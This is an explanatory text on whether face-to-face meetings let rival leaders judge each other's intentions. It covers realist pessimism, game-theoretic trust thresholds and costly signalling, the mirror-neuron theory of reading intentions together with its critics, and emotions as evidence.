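# Face-to-face diplomacy and trust between rival leaders

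## Why is it hard to know what a rival leader intends?

Face-to-face diplomacy is negotiation or conversation between leaders or senior officials in the same room. It includes formal summits between presidents, working talks between foreign ministers, and private lunches alongside larger conferences. Leaders use such meetings to settle disputes, and many claim that meeting a rival in person also showed them whether they could rely on the rival's word.

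Scholars of international relations have mostly given little weight to personal relations between leaders. *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Trusting Enemies*, Nicholas Wheeler's book about leaders who tried to make peace with hostile states. In the introduction, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the person across the table, while most academic theorizing "ignores this dimension entirely". According to *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2013), theorists regard what leaders tell each other as "cheap talk", meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true, and leaders have plenty of motive to deceive. Holmes thinks the negotiators are closer to the truth.

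Negotiators' experience alone can't show whether leaders can judge a rival's intentions, because a negotiator's testimony is good evidence of what convinced the negotiator, which may differ from what was true. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* (2012) that leaders rely heavily on their impressions of one another and treat them as credible signs of sincerity. Leaders could think this way even if their impressions were usually wrong.

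### The problem of intentions

Scholars in this debate use "intentions" to mean something narrower than a state's hopes or character. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, defines them in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) as plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. These plans are distinct from goals, so an outsider who has correctly identified a state's goal still doesn't know its plan. For example, a government that wants only its own safety may plan to stay quiet, or it may plan to destroy the neighbour that worries it.

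The problem of intentions is the difficulty of finding out what a rival plans to do, and it starts with secrecy. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, points out that outsiders can see and count weapons, whereas intentions are in the minds of decision makers. *The Gathering Storm* (Mearsheimer 2010) applies this to China. Intentions are not much easier to discover in open societies. According to Rosato, even in the United States only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed.

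Asking a rival leader directly reveals little, because leaders can gain by lying. A leader who plans an attack wants to look peaceful so that the victim relaxes, while one who plans no attack may want to look dangerous to deter others. Both assurances and threats could therefore come from either kind of leader. Rosato adds that all great powers know this about each other, which makes them even more uncertain.

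Intentions are also hard to know because they can change. Even if a leader learned exactly what a rival was planning today, by next year a new weapon might have appeared, an alliance might have broken up, the same people might have changed their minds, or other people might be in charge. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that leaders who sincerely favour the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." Rosato considers the uncertainty about present plans slight compared with the uncertainty about future ones.

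Even with hindsight and access to the archives, scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination. Specialists debate a similar question about China today in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). One side reads Beijing's official statements as a sign that its intentions have stayed constant. A critic responds that even if China's goals are the same, its tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown.

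A meeting helps with some of these obstacles more than others. It might help with secrecy and lying, since one of the few people who know the plan is in the room. It is poor evidence of what that person will want after a recession or a coup attempt, and almost none of what a successor will want.

### The security dilemma

Uncertainty about a rival's intentions matters more because governments can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying an honest neighbour, but the steps one state takes for its own safety often make another feel threatened. This problem is called the security dilemma.

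Jervis illustrates this difficulty with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a fleet of that size could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British meant to do with it. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy, as the Germans knew.

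Cooperation between rivals can fail even when nobody lies. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau about hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one of them leaves his post to catch a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will chase a rabbit is better off chasing one first, and if he voices his suspicion, he makes the others more likely to do the same. In the international version, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the hunter left with nothing is the state that disarmed while its rivals kept their weapons. According to Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the central lesson of Jervis's article is that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

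If two governments are enemies largely because each misunderstands the other, correcting those misunderstandings through face-to-face diplomacy could help a great deal. A good conversation between leaders will not change much when their governments are enemies because they want incompatible things.

### The case for pessimism

Mearsheimer doubts that anyone can reliably know what a rival intends. He belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics by the competition among states that have no government above them. In *Conversations in International Relations*, an interview, Mearsheimer (2006) argued that this lack of a higher authority is not enough by itself to make states afraid. If every state wanted only to survive, and all of them knew it, none would have a reason to attack or to worry about attack. States fear each other because any of them might turn out to be aggressive,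 and their future intentions are, in his words, "simply unknowable". A state in trouble also has no higher authority to call for help, so its leaders do best to make it as powerful as they can.

Rosato reaches much the same conclusion by rejecting indirect ways of inferring intentions, both in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (*International Security*, winter 2014/15) and in the policy brief on China. He disagrees with scholars who hope to infer a state's plans from what kind of state it is. Democratic leaders, he argues, can get round a peaceful public by using their privileged information and their authority over security. He also argues that sharing an ideology guarantees little, since he counts the First World War as a fight between Germany and four other liberal great powers. He is also sceptical of scholars who look to behaviour, because he thinks great powers seldom disarm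 in earnest and the big security institutions have not penalized members for breaking the rules. In his view, a state's past record is a guide only while its leaders, their goals and their circumstances stay the same. He concludes that Washington and Beijing can do or say little to persuade each other of lasting peaceful intent, and that conflict between them "is destiny".

Mearsheimer and Rosato establish that leaders cannot be certain of a rival's intentions, above all in the distant future, but their conclusion goes further than this supports. Leaders hardly ever need certainty, only odds good enough for the particular step they are considering, and how good those odds must be depends on what happens if they guess wrong. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Both had the same gaps in their knowledge of Europe, but these were much less dangerous for Britain, which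 was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown himself before stopping him. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait.

Mearsheimer's position is less absolute than his reputation suggests. In the 2006 interview he agreed that adversaries can cooperate, citing the arms control agreements between Moscow and Washington, and that they can even become friends. He also said his theory would suffer "a mortal blow" if someone proved that states can communicate their intentions.

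### The case for reassurance

Some scholars think that states can work out a rival's intentions, at least some of the time, by looking for actions that a peaceful government would take and an aggressive one would not. Scholars call such an action a costly signal. The standard example is a government that builds only defensive weapons and so gives up the means of conquest, which is a small loss for a peaceful government but would ruin the plans of an aggressive one.

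Mearsheimer accepts this in theory but objects that in practice almost nothing is purely defensive. Delegates to the 1932 disarmament conference tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive, but could not settle how to classify tanks and aircraft carriers. He sees the same problem in the Pacific, where most Chinese leaders consider their growing navy defensive but, he predicts, none of China's neighbours will. His interviewer countered that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut forces suited to a surprise attack and the West slowly came to believe him. Mearsheimer answered that the West relaxed because Soviet power collapsed.

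In Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*, four scholars responded to Rosato's article under the question "Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?" The reassurance view seems better than the pessimists' view for limited steps over a few years, when a government can watch what its rival does and stop if it doesn't like what it sees. The pessimists' view is hard to answer for plans a decade out.

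One theory holds that observers judge a rival's intentions by its costly actions, and another that they judge by its military strength. Neither gives face-to-face diplomacy much of a role, since a government can observe a rival's tank divisions from a distance. Leaders, though, seem to rely on other evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) compares both theories with the idea that observers attend selectively to certain kinds of evidence, using the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union and British assessments of Nazi Germany. Political leaders gave great weight to vivid personal information and sometimes ignored costly signals, while intelligence agencies focused on weapons. So a president and the president's own analysts can draw different conclusions about a rival from the same events.

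### Sincerity, trust, signals and indices

A leader is sincere when what he says matches what he now means to do. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone who could harm you, expecting that they won't. Relying on a sincere leader can still be risky, because he may change his mind, lose office, or turn out not to control his own army. Wheeler divides trustworthiness into intent, integrity, and the capacity to deliver on a promise, and sincerity has no bearing on the last. He also distinguishes calculative trust, a judgment that the odds and stakes favour relying on someone, from the bonded trust he describes in his book, in which a leader stops calculating the risk of betrayal by a particular person.

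To judge whether a leader is sincere, observers can use the distinction between signals and indices that Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Most later work on meetings has used it. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning the sender chooses, so a liar can send it as readily as an honest person. An index is behaviour that observers take as evidence because they think it is hard to fake. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an overview of his work, describes indices as too demanding to fake, or too integral to what the actor is. For example, a promise of peace is a signal, but a flash of fear on the face of the person making it might be an index.

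Jervis defined an index as a sign that observers believe is hard to fake, so a clever enough actor can exploit that belief. Wheeler's theory depends on leaders picking up an "index of trustworthiness" from each other in person, but he and Holmes have also written about "fake bonding", in which a leader feigns warmth to win concessions. Experiments can test whether faces and voices are in fact hard to fake.

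### Four claims about meetings

The statement that meetings build trust between rivals can mean at least four things:

1. Meetings reveal sincerity.
2. Meetings create trust.
3. Leaders' trust changes state policy.
4. The resulting policy is wise.

People often confuse whether a leader can tell that a rival is sincere with whether the rival's state will follow him. These questions need different evidence. Laboratory experiments can test whether people spot liars, but not whether an army will obey a prime minister who has befriended a rival leader.

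Trust, warmth and an accurate reading of intentions do not always occur together. A skilled deceiver can create trust while revealing nothing, and a visit may show a rival's sincerity without producing any warmth. Janice Gross Stein of the University of Toronto, reviewing Wheeler's book for Jervis and colleagues, cites the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 trip to Israel. Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but in her account most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly. Wheeler replies that Begin did not. The trip was itself a public and dangerous act, so it is hard to say how much anyone learned from the conversation.

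Even when leaders trust each other, their states may not act differently. Wheeler finds that the prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other in the late 1990s, and that Pakistan's army chief then wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who reviewed Wheeler's book, objects that he has no theory of how trust spreads from two people to their governments. Scholars call this the aggregation problem, and Wheeler admits he hasn't solved it.

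After meeting the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in Singapore in 2018, President Trump said "I do trust him" and suspended military exercises with South Korea without consulting South Korea, Japan or the Pentagon. Trust may have led directly to that decision, but whether the decision was wise depended on what Kim intended. Wheeler, who has more faith in such meetings than most of his colleagues, accepts that this kind of conciliation becomes "seriously misguided, and potentially dangerous" when the other leader means harm.

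## When can words that cost nothing be believed?

A leader who can't be sure that a rival is sincere has to decide how much doubt to accept. Game theorists have a precise way to work this out, and the same mathematics leads many scholars to give little weight to what leaders tell each other in private. This approach is called rationalist because it assumes that each side pursues its own goals and revises its beliefs consistently as evidence comes in. Private conversation can matter more under these assumptions than critics of the approach sometimes suggest.

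### The trust threshold

The political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguishes two types of state in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, like the hunter in Rousseau's story who would rather have the stag. An untrustworthy state would rather take the other side's concession and give nothing back. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being trustworthy.

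Suppose a government is considering a concession, such as pulling troops back from a border. If the rival reciprocates, the government gains G. If the rival exploits the concession, the government loses L. Holding back yields zero. If p is the probability that the rival will reciprocate, the concession is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is zero or more whenever p is at least

p* = L / (G + L)

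which is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of reciprocation at which cooperating is worth the risk.

If a concession could gain 4 or lose 6, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. If the possible loss is 36, the threshold rises to 36/40, or 0.9. A leader who is 75 per cent confident in a rival should therefore make the first concession, worth 1.5 on average, and refuse the second, worth −6, even though the leader's opinion of the rival is the same in both cases. By the same arithmetic, Austria needed better odds than Britain in Jervis's comparison.

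The threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because even a trustworthy rival may hold back out of fear. Say a leader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is trustworthy, and a 70 per cent chance that a trustworthy rival would feel safe enough to cooperate. The chance of reciprocation is then only 56 per cent, which is too low even for the smaller risk. A leader who enters a meeting with these beliefs has to both learn something about the rival and calm the rival's fears.

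### Why assurances fail

Now suppose the leader starts out 50 per cent confident that the rival is trustworthy, with a threshold of 60 per cent, and the rival says in private that his country wants peace. To update this belief, the leader multiplies the starting odds by the probability that a trustworthy rival would say this, divided by the probability that an untrustworthy one would. Both types are certain to say it, so the ratio is one and the leader is still 50 per cent confident.

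If a leader believed a rival's assurances when they were only cheap talk, every untrustworthy rival would have a reason to offer them, and believing them would be a mistake. Cheap talk fails here because trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals both gain from being believed. The argument applies to public and private conversations alike, and it doesn't assume that diplomats are unusually dishonest.

### Actions that an insincere leader would avoid

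A costly signal works because a trustworthy government is more likely to send it than an untrustworthy one. In a hypothetical case, a government offers to scrap the bridging equipment its army would need for an invasion. If it is trustworthy, it loses 2 by scrapping the equipment but gains 4 from the cooperation that follows, so it goes ahead. If it is untrustworthy, it hopes to gain 7 by exploiting its neighbour's trust but would lose 8 by scrapping the equipment, so it refuses. A neighbour who sees the equipment scrapped can therefore conclude that the government is trustworthy.

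Real signals separate trustworthy governments from untrustworthy ones less cleanly. If 90 per cent of trustworthy governments would take some step and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones would, the step triples the odds that a government is trustworthy, and a leader who put the probability at 0.5 raises it to 0.75. That is enough for the concession with a threshold of 0.6 but not for the one with a threshold of 0.9. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal has to harm a dishonest sender but need not harm an honest one.

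In his book, Kydd applied this logic to two states that deal with each other twice, first over a smaller stake and then over a larger one. If the first stake is tiny, an untrustworthy state will cooperate to win trust it can exploit later. If it is very large, even a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. Kydd showed that there is always a range in between where only trustworthy states cooperate, because being exploited hurts both types equally, but only the untrustworthy type gives up a gain by cooperating. Very suspicious states just have to start with smaller steps, so Kydd concluded that states which only want security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

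Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They paired players at random and paid each one in a way that favoured either cooperation (the trustworthy type) or exploitation. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each pair then played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from a fifth to double those of the second. Trustworthy players made up less than 60 per cent of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been middling, as Kydd's model implies.

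Starting beliefs mattered far more than Kydd expected. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was only one in three, trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after moderate first-round stakes and under conditions deliberately designed to favour the theory. The players were students playing for about a dollar, so the results may not apply to national leaders. They also could not talk to each other, so the experiment is evidence about actions, not meetings. Still, it suggests that enemies will find it harder to reassure each other than perfectly rational players would.

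### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, for instance on mobilizing troops. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. An honest leader who ties their hands expects no penalty, because they intend to keep the commitment.

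Both methods seem to suit threats better than reassurance. Yoder points out that many publics like toughness, so they may punish a leader who backs down from a threat but forgive one who breaks a promise to an enemy. He cites experiments in which voters punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. The drawback of sinking costs is that cutting its army to reassure one rival exposes a government to others, so even a peaceful government may refuse.

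Rising powers also have trouble reassuring other states, because a state that is still weak has good reason to behave well whatever it plans to do later. Yoder thinks this is why China found it so hard to reassure the United States in the early 2000s. American observers could see that China was mostly cooperating, but they also knew that a hostile China would have done the same while its power grew.

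Small costs may not help much either. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. One is a cost the sender is committed to bearing in instalments, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The other is a cost the sender bears now but can recover by keeping his word. In Quek's experiments, recoverable costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. If leaders think the same way, a handshake that causes a day of bad headlines won't persuade a rival of much.

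### When private words are informative

Rationalists have also found several situations in which a leader can learn from words that cost nothing. One is when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a government needs between 0 and 100 units of aid, with every amount equally likely, and only the government knows the figure. Its ally wants to give exactly that amount, but the government wants 10 units more. An exact request isn't credible, because the government would pad it.

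A vague request can be believed. Suppose a government wants 10 units more than it needs, and both it and its ally understand "a little" to mean a need of less than 30 and "a lot" to mean more. The ally responds with the average need in each case, which is 15 units for "a little" and 65 for "a lot". A government that needs 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly asks for a little. One that needs 40 wants 50, which is closer to 65, so it honestly asks for a lot. If the government wanted 25 or more units beyond its need, even these vague requests could not be believed.

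Rivals who both dread an accidental war share an interest in preventing one, so they can tell each other useful things about how to do it. Talk is less helpful for finding out whether a rival is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy rival also wants to seem trustworthy.

Leaders may also be honest because they will need people to believe them later. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), Anne Sartori argued that a state caught bluffing finds it harder to use diplomacy in its next dispute. A state therefore often does better to admit that it doesn't care much about an issue and save its threats for the issues it does care about. A leader who expects a long series of ordinary disputes has good reason to be honest, but one who thinks a single successful lie would settle the whole rivalry has much less.

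Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a leader who makes a threat in private may drive the other side to arm, look for new allies or strike first. A leader who cared little about the issue wouldn't run that risk, so the threat is informative even though it is only words. Reassurance rarely carries that risk, because it encourages the listener to relax, which is what a deceiver wants.

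Promises can also become credible because of how others react to them. In the model from *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders who want to cooperate can reveal this just by saying so, provided that firms respond with expensive changes to their business. Presumably a leader who meant to cheat would not want those firms to bear that cost. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that even keeping up a friendly public story can reassure a rival, because a hostile government would have to hide its real policy to do so, which is burdensome.

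The exception that best fits private summitry comes from Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013). If a leader faces strong opposition at home to any deal with an enemy and secretly gives that enemy an assurance, the enemy can damage the leader by revealing it. The assurance therefore carries a risk, even though it consists only of words. Yarhi-Milo examines President Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993.

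Exposure could also hurt an insincere leader, so taking that risk doesn't by itself show that a leader is sincere. Kydd's main result in 2000 was that reassurance works if trustworthy leaders are willing to run bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. That is plausible when the leader badly needs a settlement, but less so when a leader could survive a leak by telling his own hardliners that the whole thing was a trick.

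### How a summit can be costly in itself

A public meeting with an enemy can hurt a leader politically even before the talks begin. Domestic opponents can accuse the leader of weakness or of giving the enemy status, and if the talks collapse, everyone sees it. Janice Gross Stein, writing in Jervis and colleagues, notes that governments usually hold summits only when officials are reasonably confident of some agreement, partly to avoid looking like failures. Sadat famously accepted such risks when he went to Jerusalem.

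The political risk of attending a summit varies between leaders. Conventional wisdom holds that hawks are better placed than doves to make peace, because few people will believe that a known hawk has gone soft. If so, a hawk risks less by meeting a rival, and the rival should learn less from the hawk's willingness to come. However, *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) points out that research on hawks and peacemaking has concentrated on leaders who answer to voters, while most international rivalries include at least one leader who faces no real electoral check. Gorbachev made peace with the West even though he was a dove.

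Some leaders sacrifice nothing by attending a summit, because it makes them popular or gives them recognition they have long wanted. An insincere leader would happily attend such a summit. Even when attending requires a great sacrifice, it mainly shows that the leader was willing to make that sacrifice for contact, and gives little reason to believe any particular sentence spoken there. An analyst could also learn of that willingness from a newspaper, without seeing the rival in person.

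Wheeler's more basic objection to the theory is that the receiver decides whether a signal looks costly. According to Stein, this matters between enemies because people tend to explain away signs of peaceful intent from someone they have classed as an enemy. The Purdue results partly fit this. Players trusted a partner more after that partner cooperated, but far less than the model predicted.

### What the models leave out

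Defenders of personal diplomacy often complain that models miss what happens in the room. Rationalists have found many cases in which private talk is not worthless, but their standard models do leave out involuntary behaviour. In Kydd's model, states can only cooperate or defect, so it cannot show the effect of a leader hesitating, blushing or losing their temper.

Modellers could add such behaviour without changing the theory. Suppose 70 per cent of sincere leaders seem frank in conversation and 40 per cent of insincere ones do. Meeting a leader who seems frank should then raise a listener's confidence in that leader's sincerity from 0.5 to about 0.64, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. If sincere and insincere leaders seem frank equally often, the meeting should not change the listener's confidence. The two camps therefore disagree about how much better honest people are at seeming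 honest, which experiments can measure.

The standard models also fix what each state wants before the game begins, whereas Wheeler thinks that leaders who bond can come to care about each other's security. *Endogenous Preferences, Credible Signaling, and the Security Dilemma* does present a formal model in which one state's behaviour can change what the other wants. Peaceful states in that model have an extra reason to cooperate first, and sometimes to keep cooperating after a rebuff, because this might win the other side over. But the model describes how states treat each other and barely covers conversation between two people.

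Bonded trust is the hardest thing to fit into this account, because the trust threshold is a rule for leaders who weigh the odds, and Wheeler's bonded leaders have stopped doing so. If he is right, rationalist models misdescribe how some leaders think, but those leaders still run the same risks. Suppose a leader gains 4 units when a rival reciprocates trust and loses 36 when the rival doesn't. A leader who trusts completely, and whose rivals reciprocate eight times out of ten, then loses an average of 4 units each time.

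## How might a meeting reveal whether a leader is sincere?

The political scientist Marcus Holmes has tried to explain how leaders could tell in person whether a rival is sincere. In a 2013 article, he argued that the human brain has processes for reading other people's intentions from cues in face-to-face interaction, and that these make leaders more certain about each other than game-theoretic models predict. His 2018 book *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* applied the argument to summits from Munich to the end of the Cold War.

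### Theorizing and simulating

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people work out what is in someone else's mind. In the first, called theory theory, people apply general rules about behaviour. Suppose a negotiator asks whether inspectors may visit a site, and the minister pauses. The negotiator might reason that the question was easy and that people who pause at easy questions usually have something to hide, so the minister is probably hiding something. Rationalist models also treat the listener as someone who draws conclusions from evidence.

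In the second account, simulation, the negotiator uses her own mind as a model of the minister's. She puts herself in his place, notices what would make her pause like that, and supposes the same thing is going on in him. She doesn't need a rule about pauses, just as an engineer who tests a model wing in a wind tunnel doesn't need to solve the equations for airflow.

People can simulate each other deliberately, but Holmes is interested in an automatic kind of simulation. According to a review of his book by de Posch (2018), he thinks that people's brains simulate what the person in front of them is experiencing and so produce an intuition about that person's intention before any reflection. In a summit the steps would be roughly these:

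1. One leader speaks, gestures, frowns or hesitates.
2. Parts of the other leader's brain respond as if she were doing or feeling the same thing.
3. This gives her a sense of what he is trying to do.
4. She combines that sense with what she already believed about him, and may overrule it.

### Mirror neurons

The evidence for the second step comes from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Researchers at the University of Parma found them in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. Some of the cells fired whether the monkey picked up food or watched an experimenter do so.

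In *I Know What You Are Doing*, Umiltà and colleagues (2001) from the Parma group showed a monkey a spot that either held an object or was empty, then hid the spot behind a screen. When an experimenter reached behind the screen, the monkey could see the arm move but not the hand close. More than half of the mirror neurons they tested still fired when the monkey knew there was an object to grasp, but not when it knew the spot was empty, even though the visible movement was the same.

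Fogassi and colleagues (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, recorded neurons in monkeys that grasped food either to eat it or to put it in a container. Many neurons fired more strongly for one purpose than the other while the monkey was still grasping the food. Most of these kept the same preference when the monkey watched an experimenter perform the same actions, so their activity differed according to what the experimenter was about to do next.

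A monkey watching a hand move towards food has only a few possible intentions to distinguish, whereas a president might say that he plans no attack for any number of reasons. A liar and an honest person also move their mouths in much the same way when they say the same sentence, so a listener's brain could not detect the lie just by copying those movements. Holmes's argument therefore works only if sincere and insincere speakers differ in some other way, such as in their expressions or tone of voice.

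### The limits of the theory

Holmes confines his theory to specific intentions, such as whether a leader means the offer he is making now. He does not think a conversation reveals what the leader will want in ten years. Rosato's pessimism is mostly about judging those future intentions, so he and Holmes could both be right.

Mirroring also seems to be weaker between members of different groups. In a study that Holmes cites, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011) used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity. The patterns were similar when people felt sad and when they watched sad members of their own group, but not when they watched sad members of other groups. This gap was larger in more prejudiced people. The finding is a problem for a theory about enemies, who nearly always belong to different groups.

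De Posch lists other conditions that Holmes accepts. People with high emotional intelligence should be better at reading others, and narcissists and psychopaths should be worse at it. Familiarity, gender, social norms and strong prior beliefs could matter too.

Each condition is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. In Holmes's account of Munich, for instance, Chamberlain sensed Hitler's ruthlessness but set the intuition aside because he was narcissistic and believed what he wanted to believe. If a correct reading of a rival supports the theory, and a mistaken one can be explained by the leader's narcissism or stubbornness, it is hard to see what summit could count against it. A fairer test would measure these traits before anyone knew how the meeting had turned out.

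### The Belgian crisis and the testimony of diplomats

Holmes also draws on the Belgian crisis, which began in 1830 when the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king. Representatives of Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia met in London to settle the country's future. When a Dutch army invaded in August 1831, France sent troops to drive it out. The British then had to judge whether France was protecting Belgium or hoping to keep part of it. Lord Palmerston, the British Foreign Secretary, regularly met the French ambassador, Talleyrand. If Holmes is right, those conversations should have given Palmerston a better sense of French aims than written dispatches could.

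France did withdraw, but this is weak evidence of how well Palmerston had judged French intentions, because Britain had also threatened war if the troops stayed. A French government that didn't want Belgian land would have withdrawn, but one that did want it might also have withdrawn to avoid war.

Diplomats' testimony has a similar weakness. A foreign minister who writes in his memoirs that he could tell his counterpart was honest usually knows by then how the counterpart later behaved, and hindsight changes what people remember thinking. He is also less likely to write about the meetings where someone fooled him. Cables and diaries written on the day of a meeting are better evidence, because the writer did not yet know the outcome.

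Even then, researchers would have to collect the mistaken judgments along with the correct ones. They would also have to compare the diplomat's judgments with those of colleagues who had read the same files but had not attended the meeting. If those colleagues were right just as often, the meeting made the diplomat more confident but no more accurate.

### What the critics found

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok set out the best-known objections in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans* (2009). He argued that nobody had shown that monkeys need mirror neurons to understand what they see. Some people with brain damage can no longer perform certain actions but still understand them when they see others perform them. Healthy people also understand many actions they could never perform, such as a bird taking off.

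Defenders answer that mirror neurons respond to goals and not just to movements. In one experiment, monkeys learned to grasp things with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, and with reverse pliers, which close when the hand opens. The neurons behaved similarly even though the hand movements were opposite.

The psychologist Gergely Csibra accepted that mirror neurons are related to goals. But in *Action Mirroring and Action Understanding* (2007), he suggested that an observer first works out the goal in some other way, and that the motor system then reproduces the action to predict how it will unfold. The experiment with the screen fits this reading well. The monkey had already seen whether there was an object, so its mirror neurons may have reflected a conclusion reached elsewhere in its brain.

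Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) showed in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* that training can reverse mirroring. Normally, watching someone move an index finger makes the muscles of one's own index finger readier to move. The researchers trained volunteers to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move primed the little finger instead. People seem to learn this kind of mirroring by seeing and doing things at the same time, and it can presumably change without their losing track of which finger they are watching.

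In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed a further decade of research, including brain scans, patient studies and brain-stimulation experiments. They concluded that the areas containing mirror neurons help people distinguish types of grip and copy movements. They found no similar support for the idea that these areas help people infer what someone intends, the step Holmes's argument most needs.

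Mirroring has also been hard to measure in humans. Hobson and Bishop (2016) examined a common method, which looks for a drop in one of the brain's electrical rhythms, and judged the effect weak, unreliable and easy to confuse with another rhythm. Other researchers interpreted the same findings more favourably, though both sides wanted better methods.

Some recent work is more favorable to mirror neurons. Bonini and colleagues (2022), in *Mirror Neurons 30 Years Later*, described cells with mirror properties in many parts of the brain and in several species, and argued that they play a role in social interaction. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothalamic Neurons That Mirror Aggression*, found cells in mice that are active both when a mouse fights and when it watches a fight. These studies show that brains respond to what others are doing, but not that mirroring separates sincere promises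 from false ones. A mouse that responds to a fight in progress has not detected a plan to start one. On present evidence, mirror neurons probably don't explain how leaders read intentions.

### What is left without mirror neurons

Leaders might still be good at reading each other's intentions, since people can have an ability without anyone knowing how it works. But Holmes loses his main reason for expecting them to be good at it. If the brain gave people direct access to intentions, they would normally read them accurately, and errors would need explaining. Without that premise, his claim depends on how often people judge intentions correctly, which lie-detection experiments can measure.

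Another weakness of simulation is that it works best when the two minds are alike. A cautious leader who asks herself why she would make a certain offer will tend to think of cautious reasons, and so may misjudge a rival who takes risks.

*Toward a second-person neuroscience* offers a better argument for meetings, which is that understanding other people is fundamentally different when we interact with them than when we only watch them. Much of the classic mirror neuron research involved watching. In a conversation, a leader can ask something the other has not prepared for, see how he reacts, and ask again. That could produce differences between honest and dishonest people that would never appear in a speech. It also means that results from people watching film clips are unreliable evidence about summits, whether those results favor meetings or not. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and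 Wheeler, 2019) takes up the separate question of why some leaders hit it off and others don't.

### Emotions as evidence

Seanon Wong's *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy* bases its account on appraisal theory rather than mirror neurons. Appraisal theory is the idea in psychology that emotions arise from how people judge a situation in light of what they want. People feel fear when something unpleasant and uncertain is coming and they doubt they can cope with it, and anger when they blame someone else for getting in their way. Wong reasons from the emotion back to the judgment behind it, so a diplomat who sees that her counterpart is angry can infer that he thinks she is blocking something he cares about.

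Displays of emotion can tell negotiators things that neither would believe if the other just said them. Wong describes an experiment by Pietroni and colleagues in which people negotiated over two issues. Each side cared more about a different issue, but the negotiators didn't know this. Repeated anger about an issue showed that someone cared about it, while happiness suggested that they cared less. Over several rounds, people worked out where their priorities differed and reached deals that gave each side more of what it valued most.

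Diplomats can fake emotions, but Wong's first answer is that they can't do so perfectly. Some genuine feeling escapes, as with a poker player's "tells", and even a small chance of such a leak, which Jervis would call an index, makes a meeting informative.

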